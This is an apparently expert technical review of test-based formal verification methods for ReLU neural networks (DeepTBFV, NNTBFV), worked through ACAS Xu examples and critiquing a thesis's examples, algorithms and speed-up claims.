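y₁ = (−x₁ + 2x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 3x₂

y₂ = (−x₁ + 2x₂) + 0.5(x₁ + x₂) = −0.5x₁ + 2.5x₂.

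The three neurons and four output bounds give seven inequalities in x₁ and x₂. The thesis lists them without working out the set they describe, but this is easy to do because three of the inequalities imply the other four.

| Origin | Inequality | Side of the derived set? |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron active | −x₁ + 2x₂ > 0 | no |
| Second neuron inactive | 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | yes |
| Third neuron active | x₁ + x₂ > 0 | no |
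| y₁ > 5 | 3x₂ > 5 | yes |
| y₁ < 7 | 3x₂ < 7 | no |
| y₂ > 3 | −0.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ > 3 | no |
| y₂ < 5 | −0.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ < 5 | yes |

The derived precondition is a triangle with corners (−5/3, 5/3), (5/6, 5/3) and (10/9, 20/9). The test (1, 2) lies on the edge between the second and third corners, because the second neuron's pre-activation there is 0.

Readers who recompute the example from the thesis may get a different answer because its formula for the second neuron changes. The diagram and second step use −2x₁ − x₂, but the later steps use 2x₁ − x₂, which produces the triangle. With the diagram's formula, the second pre-activation is −4, and the same calculation produces a hexagon with the test in its interior.

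### What the triangle proves

Within the test's region, every input inside the triangle satisfies the postcondition, and every input outside the triangle violates it. For example, (0, 2.1) has the same activation pattern as the test but lies outside the triangle, and its second output is 5.25, which is too high.

The proof covers only inputs in the region. Since (1, 2) lies on the boundary, any increase in x₁ with x₂ fixed at 2 leaves the region. At (1.1, 2), for example, the second neuron is active and the formulas for y₁ and y₂ no longer apply. The outputs there are 5.8 and 4.85, which still satisfy the postcondition, but at (1.2, 2) they are 5.6 and 5.2, which do not. DeepTBFV needs another test to distinguish these two inputs. Vincent and Schwager require their method's starting point to lie inside a region, not on a boundary.

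Haiyi Liu's thesis defines an explanation as a box, which consists of one interval for each input. The box must contain the test, and the network must assign the same class to every point in it. A person can read a box one input at a time. The triangle is also not an explanation in this sense, because backward substitution produces inequalities that mix the inputs. Liu acknowledges that users cannot understand these inequalities intuitively, but gives no procedure for turning them into a box.

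Such a conversion could lose most of the result. In the example, any box that contains the test and fits inside the triangle must have the test as its lower right corner. The largest such box runs from about 0.5 to 1 in x₁ and from 2 to about 2.1 in x₂, covering only 7% of the triangle.

A further problem is that someone has to choose the postcondition. The definition of an explanation asks only for the same class, which in the example means that y₁ remains larger than y₂. On the test's region,

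y₁ − y₂ = 0.5(x₁ + x₂),

and this is positive wherever the third neuron is active. The network therefore prefers the first class on the entire region, an infinite wedge that starts at the origin. The triangle is smaller only because of the bounds 5, 7, 3 and 5, so it reflects Haiyi Liu's choice of numbers more than the network's classification. For classifiers, the thesis also suggests requiring the winning output to exceed the others, within upper and lower limits such as −128 and 127 for a network with 8-bit outputs. It leaves a general method for choosing postconditions to future work.

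The underlying calculation is older than DeepTBFV. Suppose the acceptable outputs are those with Gy ≤ g, and the network computes y = Cx + d on a region. The acceptable inputs in that region are then those with

GCx ≤ g − Gd.

Vincent and Schwager use this formula to compute which inputs lead to a given set of outputs, and their program repeats the calculation in one region after another. Xu and colleagues credit Bastani and colleagues with verifying robustness in very small regions by linear programming as early as 2016. The tool Prophecy inferred preconditions from activation patterns before DeepTBFV did. DeepTBFV mainly adds the connection to TBFV. The thesis demonstrates DeepTBFV only on the three-neuron network, so there is no evidence yet of how useful its explanations are for trained networks.

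### How many regions does a network have?

Proving a property region by region for every admissible input requires checking every region that the precondition touches. A network with n ReLU neurons has 2ⁿ conceivable activation patterns, so an ACAS Xu network, with 300 ReLU neurons, has 2³⁰⁰.

Most of these patterns never occur. Vincent and Schwager enumerated the regions of a random network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons and found 166, out of 1,048,576 conceivable patterns. In tests by Böing and colleagues, about 1% of the patterns were feasible.

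*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) explains why the number of linear regions is usually so far below the maximum. Along a straight line through the input space, a new region begins whenever some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero. With random weights, a single neuron's pre-activation is unlikely to cross zero many times. Each neuron therefore adds a roughly constant number of regions, and the total along the line grows in proportion to the number of neurons rather than exponentially.

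For networks with several inputs, the same two researchers derived an estimate in a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019). (They call the regions "activation regions", because different patterns occasionally yield the same affine function.) The estimate for a network with more neurons than inputs is

(number of neurons)ⁿ / n!,

where n is now the number of inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so the estimate is 300⁵/120, or about 2 × 10¹⁰. This is minute compared with 2³⁰⁰, but it still means twenty billion regions.

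The estimate is an average for networks with random weights, and Hanin and Rolnick proved their upper bound only up to a constant that could in principle grow during training. In their experiments, networks with 96 neurons and two inputs started with close to the predicted 4,608 regions. Training them to memorise random labels raised the number by no more than a small factor, even though having many regions should help with that task.

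The bound helps little for image classifiers, because it returns to 2 to the power of the number of neurons when a network has more inputs than neurons. The digit classifier that Xu and colleagues tested has 784 inputs and 60 hidden neurons, so the bound is 2⁶⁰, about 10¹⁸.

A precondition usually covers only part of the input space, which reduces the number of regions to check. Even so, Vincent and Schwager report that an input set can contain 100,000 to a million regions for networks with only a few hundred neurons, and that no known method estimates the number accurately without enumerating the regions. A large precondition can also slow verification. In *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020), Yang, Tran and colleagues computed the exact outputs of the ACAS Xu networks, but their method was slower than the tool ReluVal on φ₁. They attributed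 this to the property's large input range, which contains many linear regions.

The reach of a single test shrinks as networks grow. The distance from an input x to the edge of its region is the smallest value of |z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖ over all neurons, where z is a neuron's pre-activation and ∇z its gradient. Hanin and Rolnick measured this distance at 10,000 points for networks trained on handwritten digits. The average stayed roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. With 300 neurons, an input would typically be 0.001 to 0.005 from the nearest boundary, though the region may extend much further in other directions.

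### From one region to all of them

A complete proof can start from a single region. Vincent and Schwager, like Xu and colleagues, use linear programming to find which of the region's inequalities form its sides and which are redundant. Crossing a side changes the state of at least one neuron and leads to a neighbouring region, where the verifier repeats the exact check. The search ends when it has visited every region that the precondition touches or, as Vincent and Schwager emphasise, as soon as it finds a counterexample in one of them.

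Böing and colleagues separate the two tasks by first enumerating the feasible paths with symbolic execution and then checking the property on each. Checking feasibility after every layer saves a lot of time because an infeasible partial path rules out all its continuations. For a network with 19 ReLU neurons, a naive enumeration had not finished after five days, while the layer-by-layer version took five hours, or 50 minutes when run in parallel.

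For a network with 38 ReLU neurons, enumerating the paths took 15 hours, and checking the property then took less than six minutes. The solver MathSAT took 43 minutes to verify the same property on the whole network at once. The list of paths can be reused, but at these speeds it would save time overall only after about 24 properties of similar difficulty.

### No loops to avoid

For ordinary programs, the main advantage of proving one path at a time is that it requires no loop invariants. This advantage disappears for feed-forward networks, because a proof about the whole network needs no invariants either. The code for a neuron at the start of this section contains a for-loop, but the network's architecture fixes the number of passes, so one can write the loop out as a single sum. Haiyi Liu also notes that running a network involves no iteration, so the Hoare rules for assignment, sequence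 and conditions are enough.

The restriction avoids the division into cases that makes verification NP-hard, but only by leaving the other cases unexamined. Liu and colleagues name the explosion in the number of paths as one of the two difficulties that motivated DeepTBFV. The method makes each path easy to analyse but does not reduce the number of paths.

The corrected fare program had two paths, so two tests and two proofs were enough. If a network's precondition includes inputs from 100,000 regions, a thousand tests can reach at most 1% of those regions, even if the proof for each is exact. Merging the tests' activation patterns into a single, smaller network covers more inputs with the same tests, but that network is no longer an affine function, so analysing it requires a verifier again.

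## How can a network's specification be divided into cases?

The fare program's specification listed its cases, called functional scenarios, and each one got its own test. Specifications for neural networks seldom contain the guards that define such cases, so an engineer who wants to apply TBFV to a network has to find the cases elsewhere.

### One property, one scenario

A typical ACAS Xu property contains only one case. The precondition of φ₃, for example, is one box, and the same condition on the scores applies throughout it. In functional scenario form, the only guard is "true", so the test condition is the whole precondition. One test anywhere in the box therefore satisfies the rule of one test per scenario.

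Two of the ten properties seem to contain more than one case. Property φ₆ concerns intruders more than 0.7 radians to either side, so its precondition consists of two boxes, but the network must advise "clear of conflict" in both. Property φ₈ allows either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" without specifying which inputs require which advisory, so both guards would be "true" and the scenarios would not be well-formed.

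The properties don't make a good list of cases either. Six of them, φ₁ to φ₆, apply to the network for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and no time left until loss of vertical separation. φ₁ and φ₂ have identical preconditions, which overlap with that of φ₆. Together, the six preconditions cover less than 0.1% of the box in φ₇, which spans every angle, distances up to 60,760 feet and the full range of speeds.

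For local robustness, the precondition is a small ball around one example x₀, in which each input differs from x₀ by at most ε. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, require the network to keep the label that it assigns to x₀. The most obvious test, x₀ itself, then passes by definition. It could fail if the label came from the dataset instead, but benchmarks often use images that the network already classifies correctly. For example, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes a set of properties for handwritten digits that uses 15 correctly classified images, with ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.05.

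Adding more examples does not turn such balls into a complete list of cases. If pixels range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, each ball is a cube with sides of at most 0.1. For an image of 784 pixels, it covers at most 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the input space. Most of that space is noise that nobody would show to a digit classifier, but separating the noise from the digits requires the precondition that nobody can write. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), research concentrates on local robustness because specifying the required function for images and text is often impractical, if not impossible.

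Some properties have no scenario form. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) distinguishes domain-specific properties, such as those of ACAS Xu, from hyper-properties, which relate several runs of a network. Monotonicity, for example, requires the larger of two inputs to produce a larger output, so a test on a single input cannot check it.

According to Ladner and colleagues, competition specifications may combine several alternatives in both the precondition and the postcondition. Engineers could therefore list the cases in this file format if they knew what the cases were.

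### Precondition partition

Haiyi Liu's thesis offers a substitute as part of NNTBFV, a method that uses tests to shrink a network before handing it to a verifier. The substitute, precondition partition, cuts the input range into smaller boxes, or cells. It starts from a precondition with one interval for each of the m inputs:

PR₁ ∧ PR₂ ∧ … ∧ PRₘ.

The engineer chooses a number s and splits every interval into s non-overlapping parts. Each cell combines one part from each interval, so the set of all cells is the Cartesian product of the divided intervals.

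In the thesis's example, two inputs i₁ and i₂ both range over [2, 4], and Haiyi Liu splits each interval at 3, which gives four cells. Of the network's four hidden neurons, h₁ and h₃ compute ReLU(i₁ − i₂), and h₂ and h₄ compute ReLU(i₂ − i₁). Each of the two outputs is the sum of all four neurons, which equals 2|i₁ − i₂|. Liu runs two tests in each cell.

| i₁ | i₂ | Tests | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
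| [2, 3) | [2, 3) | (2, 2.5) | h₂, h₄ |
| | | (2.5, 2) | h₁, h₃ |
| [2, 3) | [3, 4] | (2, 3) and (2.5, 4) | h₂, h₄ |
| [3, 4] | [2, 3) | (3, 2) and (4, 2.5) | h₁, h₃ |
| [3, 4] | [3, 4] | (3, 4) | h₂, h₄ |
| | | (4, 3) | h₁, h₃ |

Within each of the first and last cells, the tests follow different paths. This is because the network's behaviour changes where i₁ = i₂, and a cut at 3 leaves parts of this line inside both cells. Finer cuts do not remove the problem, because with s equal parts per input, the line still runs through s of the s² cells. Two cases would be enough if the boundary followed the line, but precondition partition cuts one input at a time and cannot produce a slanted boundary.

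(The outputs in the thesis do not follow from its printed weights. Haiyi Liu reports an output of 4 for the input (2, 2), where the weights give 0. The thesis also requires both outputs to lie between 6 and 8, but with these weights neither can exceed 4 anywhere in the square.)

### Does one test represent its cell?

The fare specification starts a new case at age 12 because the required fare changes there. Precondition partition gives every cell the same postcondition and sets the boundaries between cells without regard to what the network should do, so the specification gives no reason to think that one test represents the rest of its cell.

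Suppose the postcondition in the example were that the first output is at most 1.5. Both tests in the first cell give an output of 1 and pass. But inputs in 6.25% of the cell fail, including (2.9, 2), which gives 1.8. A tester who relied on the uniformity hypothesis would miss these failures.

A proof needs no such hypothesis. As with program paths, proving every cell proves the whole precondition, provided that the cells cover it. For each cell, a verifier has to show that no input x satisfies

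cell(x) ∧ ¬Q(N(x)).

The thesis negates the cell instead of the postcondition. Taken literally, the query would return inputs outside the cell with acceptable outputs, which are not counterexamples. Haiyi Liu's half-open intervals prevent both overlaps between cells, which would only duplicate work, and gaps, which would invalidate the conclusion.

The difficulty is the number of cells, which is sᵐ.

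| Inputs that vary | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the example) | 4 | 100 |
| 5 (ACAS Xu) | 32 | 100,000 |
| 784 (a small image) | about 10²³⁶ | 10⁷⁸⁴ |

At one second per cell, checking 100,000 cells would take almost 28 hours for one property of one network. Inputs that the precondition fixes don't need to be split, so φ₄, which sets the intruder's relative heading to exactly 0, needs only 16 cells at s = 2. For images, cutting each pixel's range even once produces far too many cells to check if every pixel can vary. Many verifiers limit the number of cells by splitting a box only after failing to prove the property on it.

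A fine grid also leaves most cells without a test, because each existing test that meets the precondition belongs to exactly one cell and no dataset has anywhere near 10²³⁶ images. Haiyi Liu lets the engineer choose s and leaves comparing different ways of dividing the inputs to future work.

### Cases from a trusted model

Some network specifications have guards, usually because the network replaces something whose correct behaviour is already known. For example, Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark containing learned indexes, which are networks that replace database indexes. The specification is a list of paired intervals, and any key in an input interval must produce a position in the matching output interval. Each pair is a functional scenario. The list is exhaustive only if the input intervals also cover keys that are not in the database. Otherwise, a learned index can return anything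 for those keys.

Another benchmark in the competition divides the inputs of an aircraft-taxiing controller into regions and assigns a linear formula to each. The network's output must stay within a margin of that formula. These are also proper scenarios, but the formulas come from approximating the network itself, so a proof shows that the approximation is close but doesn't show that the aircraft taxis correctly.

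Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, take the cases from older algorithms that engineers already trust. Their tool, SpecTRA, begins with a grid much like the one in NNTBFV but then merges cells according to behaviour:

1. Divide the range of each input into equal parts.
2. Keep the cells that contain enough recorded decisions by every trusted algorithm.
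3. Drop any cell in which the algorithms between them chose every possible output, since it rules nothing out.
4. Group nearby cells with similar outputs, draw the smallest box around each group, and allow any output that an algorithm chose there.

Chaudhary and colleagues applied this to Pensieve, a network that selects one of six bitrates for the next piece of a streamed video. SpecTRA produced 30 cases from two older algorithms. In one case, the network may choose only between the two lowest bitrates if the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds of video and the last three downloads were slow. This case has the same form as the rule for children's fares, and an engineer can see why it makes sense.

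But the cases don't cover every input, and they can overlap. On test data, they cover 96% of the first algorithm's decisions and 59% of the second's, but only 13% to 26% for three versions of Pensieve. When an input falls in two boxes, both conditions apply. The second algorithm breaks the rules in 13% of the decisions they cover, even though the rules came partly from that algorithm's behaviour. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore treat the rules as guidance rather than strict requirements.

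Hand-written rules covered much less. An earlier set covered 1% of one algorithm's test decisions and 7% of the other's, and the specifications from the 2023 verification competition covered none. *AutoSpec* (2024) also generates specifications automatically and reports that they outperform expert-written ones in four domains.

### Operating conditions and class labels

Operating conditions can also define cases if they can be expressed as conditions on the network's inputs. For ACAS Xu this is easy, because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. It is harder for a network that takes camera images, because its inputs are pixels and none of them gives the distance to the car ahead. One competition benchmark avoids this problem by placing an image generator in front of the network under test. The combined network's five inputs are the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control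 the surroundings.

An engineer could divide the distance into consecutive ranges with no overlaps or gaps. The proof would then cover every image that the generator can produce within those ranges, but not real camera images that the generator cannot produce. There is no formula for counting those real images.

For a classifier, the most natural cases are the class labels. For example, if the image shows a 4, the network must answer "4". A tester can use these cases directly by drawing labelled images and estimating an error rate for each class. However, a proof requires the guard, the condition that defines each case, to be a formula, so "the image shows a 4" cannot serve as a guard as it stands.

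Boxes around labelled data are a partial replacement. The safeNLP benchmark, also in the competition, starts from sentences that a classifier should recognise, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. Its creators reword each sentence in several ways, convert the versions into vectors of 30 numbers and draw the smallest box around them. The classifier must recognise every point in the box. The box follows meaning more closely than a ball of fixed size, but a new rewording can fall outside it, and the sentences that the classifier should reject have no boxes. The tool DeepSafe groups labelled inputs into clusters and uses a verifier to check that the network treats each cluster consistently.

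Class labels are exhaustive only if every admissible input belongs to one of the classes, which may require an extra class for "none of these". They are disjoint only if no input belongs to more than one class. The classes of handwritten digits are not disjoint, because some shapes could be either a 4 or a 9.

### Counterexamples that an expert would accept

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often this ambiguity affects verification in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025). They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on three networks for handwritten digits and three for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with about 1,000 images per network and setting. They called a counterexample a false positive if a domain expert would also accept the network's new label for the altered image.

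Because people could not inspect thousands of images, a group of other classifiers replaced the expert. A label counted as acceptable if at least three of nine classifiers assigned it to a digit, or at least four of thirteen to a photograph. Afzal and colleagues report false-positive rates of 6.9% for digits and 1.95% for photographs, but these figures match only the first network and setting in each group. Their counts across all networks and settings total 190 false positives among 3,320 counterexamples for digits (5.7%) and 75 among 2,231 for photographs (3.4%).

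They then checked the first network in each group by hand. For digits, 13 of the 48 cases the classifiers had labelled false positives were real errors, and 44 of the 647 they had labelled errors were acceptable. There were therefore 79 false positives out of 695, or 11.4%, and the classifiers had recognised only 35 of them. (The paper gives 12.86%, which is inconsistent with these counts and with its figure of 88.63% for real errors.) For photographs, the false-positive rate from the manual check was 5.7%.

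Finally, Afzal and colleagues relaxed the property so that the network could output any label that the classifiers accepted for the original image, instead of having to keep one label. The table compares the results for the first digit network at ε = 0.03, using the manual judgements.

| Result | One label required | Several labels allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | 616 | 660 |
| False positive | 79 | 22 |
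| Proved robust | 294 | 307 |
| Timeout | 4 | 4 |

The false-positive rate fell to 3.2%, but the verifier proved only 13 more images robust. The rate fell mostly because the verifier found a worse counterexample near the same image. For example, an image that could be a 4 or a 9 might also have a neighbour that the network classifies as an 8. The overall result for this network remained poor, so ambiguous labels distort individual counterexamples more than the overall result.

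Allowing sets of labels could also remove the gaps and overlaps between cases. "Only 4", "only 9" and "4 or 9" can be three separate guards, and if an expert gives every image exactly one such set, each image satisfies exactly one guard. The expert's judgement is still not a formula. A group of classifiers can in principle be written as a formula, but a proof that used it as a guard would have to analyse all nine digit classifiers together with the network under test.

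## How does NNTBFV use tests to shrink a network?

Some of a network's neurons may be inactive on a limited set of inputs, such as one cell of a precondition, meaning they output 0 for every input in the set. Removing these neurons doesn't change the network's output on that set. NNTBFV runs tests to find neurons that appear to be inactive, removes them and passes the smaller network to a verifier. It developed from an earlier method called TBFV-INN.

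### TBFV-INN

Haiyi Liu, Shaoying Liu and three colleagues presented TBFV-INN at a workshop in October 2022. Their paper appeared in the workshop's proceedings, *Structured Object-Oriented Formal Language and Method* (2023). The method has three stages:

1. Divide the input range into cells, sort the available test and training data into them, and run the data through the network. For each cell, keep the neurons that at least one test used and delete the others with their connections. The result is one sub-network per cell.
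2. Verify each sub-network on its own cell.
3. If a sub-network fails, turn the counterexamples into training data and retrain it.

A test uses a neuron if the absolute value of the neuron's output exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0, the deleted neurons output 0 on every test in the cell, so the sub-network gives exactly the same outputs as the original network on those tests. A higher threshold also deletes neurons with small nonzero outputs, which may change the network's outputs even on those tests.

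In the second stage, the verifier computes the range of outputs that the sub-network can produce on its cell. The sub-network passes if the postcondition allows every value in that range. The workshop paper counts any disallowed value in the range as a counterexample, but this is correct only if the range is exact. Interval arithmetic, which the paper introduces as background, often gives a range that is too wide. For the small network from the beginning, it gave an upper bound of 2 for an output that never exceeds 1.

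The third stage needs a correct answer for each counterexample. TBFV-INN bases this answer on the test output closest to the counterexample's output. Suppose the output must lie between 6 and 8, a counterexample gives 4, and the cell's tests give 6.5 and 7.5. The new label is then 6.5 plus a random error small enough to keep it in the permitted range. The justification is that nearby inputs should have similar outputs, but the published algorithm measures the distance between outputs, so the chosen test's input may be far from the counterexample. The label satisfies the postcondition but isn't guaranteed to be correct for that input.

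Retraining also changes the weights, so the verifier has to check the sub-network again. Retraining doesn't change the original network, so to benefit from the repair, an engineer would have to deploy the sub-networks and send each input to the one for its cell. In *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Lahav and Katz (2021) propose such an arrangement for systems that need fast answers.

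### From tests to a smaller network

NNTBFV keeps the first two stages, adds a search for better tests and leaves retraining to future work. It appeared online in 2023 and in print the following February, in World Scientific's *International Journal of Software Engineering and Knowledge Engineering* (2024). The journal article requires a subscription, but Haiyi Liu's thesis devotes a chapter to the method. In outline, it works as follows:

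1. Run each initial test and record which hidden neurons output more than a threshold, usually 0.
2. Merge the records with a logical OR, so that a neuron counts as active if any test activated it.
3. For each neuron that is still silent, search for an admissible input that activates it, and add any new records.
4. After a set number of tries, remove the neurons that no test has activated.
5. Give the remaining network to any verifier.

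In the thesis's illustration, a network has two hidden layers of four neurons, and two tests produce these records (1 for active, 0 for inactive):

| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 1 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| Second test | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| Merged record | 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 0 |

The last neuron in each layer is silent. If the search in step 3 fails to activate them, NNTBFV removes both.

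Haiyi Liu calls the remaining network the execution path of the precondition. It is not a path in the programming sense, because each of the six remaining neurons is active in one test and inactive in the other. These neurons keep their ReLUs, and the verifier may have to consider both states of each. By the same reasoning that removes silent neurons, a linear function could replace any neuron that every test activated, but NNTBFV does not do this.

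NNTBFV runs a limited set of tests and removes the neurons that none of them activate. This approximates removing exactly the neurons that no admissible input can activate. Running every input would identify those neurons, but even if each of the five ACAS Xu inputs took only 256 values, this would require about a trillion tests. The approximation can err only by removing a neuron that some untested input would activate, since any neuron that a test activates is certainly needed for some input.

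The printed pseudocode differs from this description in two places. It overwrites the record after each test instead of merging the records, and it never resets the count of tries when it moves to another neuron. The text makes clear that the records are merged, but not whether the limit on tries applies to each neuron or to the whole search.

### Searching by gradient ascent

To activate a silent neuron, NNTBFV tries to increase its pre-activation z. The gradient ∇z(x) points in the direction in which z grows fastest, so the search repeatedly replaces the input x with

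x + η∇z(x),

where η is a small step size. The neuron's output would be no use as a target. It is 0 at the current input and usually at all nearby inputs too, so its gradient is 0 and gives no direction.

Within one linear region, z is an affine function of the input, so its gradient is constant. The search therefore moves in a straight line until it crosses into another region. Whether the search finds an activating input depends on where it starts.

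For example, give the small network from the beginning a second hidden layer with two neurons, g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and g₂ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 0.9), and let the output be y = g₁ + g₂. The neuron g₂ is active on 5.25% of the unit square. With a step size of 0.1, three starting points give three different results:

- From (0.8, 0.3), the gradient is (2, 0). One step leads to (1, 0.3), where the pre-activation of g₂ is 0.1, so the search succeeds.
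- From (0.2, 0.4), the gradient is (0, 0), because both neurons in the first layer are inactive. The search never moves.
- From (0.6, 0.9), the gradient is (1, 1). The first step leads to (0.7, 1) and the second to (0.8, 1.1), which is outside the square.

NNTBFV rejects inputs outside the precondition, and Haiyi Liu relies on a suitable step size to avoid them. In the third case no step size helps, because the search follows a straight line that leaves the square at (0.7, 1), before g₂ becomes active. Moving x₂ back to 1 after each step would let the search continue along the edge to (1, 1), where g₂ is active.

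Starting from several points also makes success more likely. But however many searches fail, they do not prove that a neuron is always inactive.

### Tests that violate the postcondition

The algorithm accepts a new test only if the test meets the precondition and the network's output meets the postcondition. The second requirement is a mistake, because a test that meets the precondition but produces an output that violates the postcondition is a counterexample. The algorithm should stop and report it, but instead discards it and counts the attempt as a failure.

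Suppose the specification for the enlarged network is y ≤ 0.9 on the unit square. An input activates g₂ exactly when it violates this postcondition. The algorithm therefore rejects every test that activates g₂ and removes the neuron, however long it searches.

Haiyi Liu assumes that all training data conform to the specification, reasoning that nobody should train a network on data that obviously violate it. This assumption may be reasonable for the initial tests, but it doesn't apply to the inputs that gradient ascent generates, which nobody has checked.

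### The demonstration network FN

The worked example for both methods is FN, the four-neuron network from the previous section, where its input square was divided into four cells with two tests in each. Both of FN's outputs must lie between 6 and 8.

In the two cells where one input is always larger than the other, the method removes the two neurons that neither test activated. With the printed weights, this is exactly right because those neurons are inactive on the whole cell. In the other two cells, the tests together activate all four neurons, so the method removes nothing.

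Haiyi Liu then reports that FN is reliable on the two cells with smaller networks. Liu writes the outputs for these cells as 2x and 2y without defining x and y. These outputs stay between 6 and 8 only if each letter stands for the larger input. The reported counterexample in the first cell is (2, 2), with an output of 4. All three results fit the formula 2·max(i₁, i₂), but the printed weights give 2|i₁ − i₂|. Using the formula from the printed weights changes the verdict for three of the four cells.

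| i₁ | i₂ | Reported result | Range of 2\|i₁ − i₂\| | Range of 2·max(i₁, i₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 3) | [2, 3) | counterexample | 0 to 2: all inputs fail | 4 to 6 (6 excluded): all inputs fail |
| [2, 3) | [3, 4] | reliable | 0 to 4: all inputs fail | 6 to 8: all inputs pass |
| [3, 4] | [2, 3) | reliable | 0 to 4: all inputs fail | 6 to 8: all inputs pass |
| [3, 4] | [3, 4] | none | 0 to 2: all inputs fail | 6 to 8: all inputs pass |

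A misprint may be the cause. If the weights from i₂ to the last two hidden neurons had the opposite signs, those neurons would compute ReLU(i₁ + i₂) and ReLU(−i₁ − i₂), and for positive inputs the outputs would be exactly 2·max(i₁, i₂). However, the workshop paper and the thesis print the same weights.

With either formula, the tests in the example reveal the fault without a verifier. Both tests in the first cell output 1 with the printed weights and 5 with the changed signs, and neither value is allowed. All eight tests fail with the printed weights, giving outputs between 1 and 3.

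### The ACAS Xu experiment

Haiyi Liu ran NNTBFV on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, rebuilt in the machine-learning library PyTorch from their published weights, to find out how many neurons the search can activate. The experiment compared NNTBFV with two other ways of choosing neurons to remove. One runs tests drawn uniformly at random from the precondition. The other, the method of Lahav and Katz, uses a verifier to determine which neurons can be active. The results for NNTBFV are averages of ten runs.

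After 30,000 iterations, NNTBFV had activated 90.67% of the neurons and random testing had activated 81.67%. The verifier's figure was 95.8%. The table converts these percentages into the number of neurons removed from a 300-neuron network.

| Method | Share active | Neurons removed | Removed in excess of the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 95.8% | about 13 | 0 |
| NNTBFV | 90.67% | 28 | about 15 |
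| Random tests | 81.67% | 55 | about 42 |

Gradient ascent helps, since it activated 27 more neurons per network than the same number of random iterations. It probably took longer, because each step needs a backward pass to compute the gradient, while a random test needs only a forward pass. The thesis doesn't compare the running times.

The last column matters more for verification. If the verifier's figure is exact, about 15 of the 28 neurons that NNTBFV removed can be active for some admissible input. More than half of the removals were therefore mistakes, and random testing produced the smallest network only because it made the most of them. Any proof about the pruned network needs a further argument before it applies to the original.

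Haiyi Liu describes NNTBFV as a good approximation of the verifier's result. This is fair for active neurons, where the two methods differ by about five percentage points. But the goal is to remove neurons, and NNTBFV's total for removed neurons is more than twice the verifier's.

The thesis does not identify the property that supplied the precondition. This matters because a narrow precondition can leave far more neurons inactive than a broad one. The thesis also gives no results for individual networks and no measure of how much the ten runs differed. The two test-based percentages correspond to exactly 272 and 245 neurons out of 300. Averages over 45 networks would rarely both be whole numbers, so these figures may describe a single network.

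The verifier's result is unsurprising for networks of this kind. Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues had already used verification to shrink aircraft collision-avoidance networks by up to 10% in *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (2019).

### Smaller cells

In a second experiment, Haiyi Liu divided the precondition of φ₁ into smaller and smaller cells and found that the share of active neurons fell. Part of this effect is guaranteed because every input in a small cell is also in the larger cell that contains it, so dividing a cell can never add to the set of neurons needed. At the limit, a cell with one input needs only the neurons active for that input.

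But the measured share can also fall because a smaller cell may receive fewer tests, and fewer tests miss more neurons. The thesis does not separate the two effects. Some of the fall is probably real, because Lahav and Katz used a verifier and found that restricting a network to small input ranges makes many neurons redundant.

Using smaller networks requires more verification runs. All five inputs vary in φ₁, so cutting each range once produces 32 cells. The total time falls only if the average cell takes less than 1/32 of the original time, including the time to generate its tests. Smaller cells also give a verifier tighter bounds even without pruning, so measuring what pruning contributes would require verifying the same cells with the full network as well.

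### The argument for a speed-up

The purpose of shrinking a network is to verify it faster. Haiyi Liu concludes that the reduction effectively improves verification speed, but the thesis contains no verification times and no verdicts on any of the ten ACAS Xu properties. The conclusion rests on a theoretical argument with three steps:

1. Verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT, which current algorithms solve in time proportional to 1.3ⁿ. The argument takes this as the time to verify a network of size n.
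2. Simplifying the network with NNTBFV takes time proportional to n².
3. Removing k% of the neurons saves k% of 1.3ⁿ, which is more than n² once n is large enough.

The figure 1.3ⁿ is a worst-case bound for formulas with n variables, so it doesn't predict how long a particular trained network takes to verify. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, 1.3ⁿ is about 10³⁴, yet Reluplex proved φ₃ on 42 of these networks in less than eight hours.

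The third step also miscalculates the saving. If verification took time proportional to 1.3ⁿ, removing 28 of 300 neurons would cut the time by a factor of about 1,500 (1.3²⁸), rather than by 9%. An improvement that large would be easy to observe, which makes the lack of a timing experiment more conspicuous.

The n² estimate for the simplification depends on how much searching the user allows. Each try runs the network forwards and backwards, which takes time roughly proportional to its number of weights (13,000 for an ACAS Xu network). NNTBFV repeats this for every silent neuron. The total time grows as n² if the network gets deeper while the width of the layers and the number of tries per neuron stay fixed, but it can grow faster if the layers also get wider.

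A fixed number of tries cannot guarantee the right answer, though. Deciding whether any admissible input activates a neuron is the same kind of problem as deciding whether a network's output can exceed a given value, and both are NP-hard. The simplification can finish quickly because it does not have to be right about every neuron it removes.

The argument would apply equally to a program that deleted a tenth of the neurons at random, because none of the argument's three steps depends on whether the deleted neurons were inactive. Random deletion also takes little time and shrinks the network by the same amount. The argument therefore shows at most that a smaller network is faster to verify in the worst case, not that the original property becomes faster to decide.

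### Which neurons take up a verifier's time?

Even a correct removal may save little time. A verifier has to split a neuron into an active and an inactive case only if the neuron could be either. If simple bounds show that its pre-activation is never positive, the verifier can set its output to 0 without a split. Removing such a neuron beforehand saves some arithmetic but doesn't reduce the number of cases to check.

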